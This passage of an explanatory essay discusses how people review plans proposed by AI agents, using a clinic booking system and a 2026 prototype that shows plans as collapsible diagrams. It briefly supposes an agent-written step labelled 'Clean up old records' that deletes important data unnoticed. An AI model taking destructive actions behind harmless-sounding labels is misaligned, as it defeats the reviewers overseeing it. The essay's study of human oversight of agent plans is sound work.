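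A more demanding version is to write down the expected steps before opening the plan. The clinic's programmer might list "new bookings, old bookings, test in summer" and see at once that one item is missing from the plan. She could do this in a minute because she knows the system. Someone who doesn't know it would write a poor list, and might then reject a good plan for departing from it.

### Letting the reviewer choose what to expand

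A tool can also show a short version of the plan and let the reviewer open the parts she wants to examine. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that displays a plan as a diagram, with a card for each task and arrows showing which tasks use the results of others. Users can collapse and expand parts of the diagram. The arrows could help the reviewer notice contradictions between steps, because she no longer has to work out the dependencies from the text.

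The prototype also lets the user select a few tasks and ask the agent to rewrite only those, so she doesn't have to reread the whole plan. But the model is given only the selected tasks and their required inputs and outputs, so it could write something that conflicts with another part of the plan.

Their user study had 13 participants and compared different ways of editing the plan. Both versions had a similar interface, so the study did not test whether people miss more flaws when some steps are collapsed. They might, because a reviewer has to decide whether to open a step from a short label, which the agent usually wrote. A step called "Clean up old records" could delete something important. The tool could keep certain steps open by default, such as those that delete data, spend money or contact people, but somebody would have to define them in advance. The conversion of old bookings is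 missing from the plan, so the reviewer will not find it by expanding steps.
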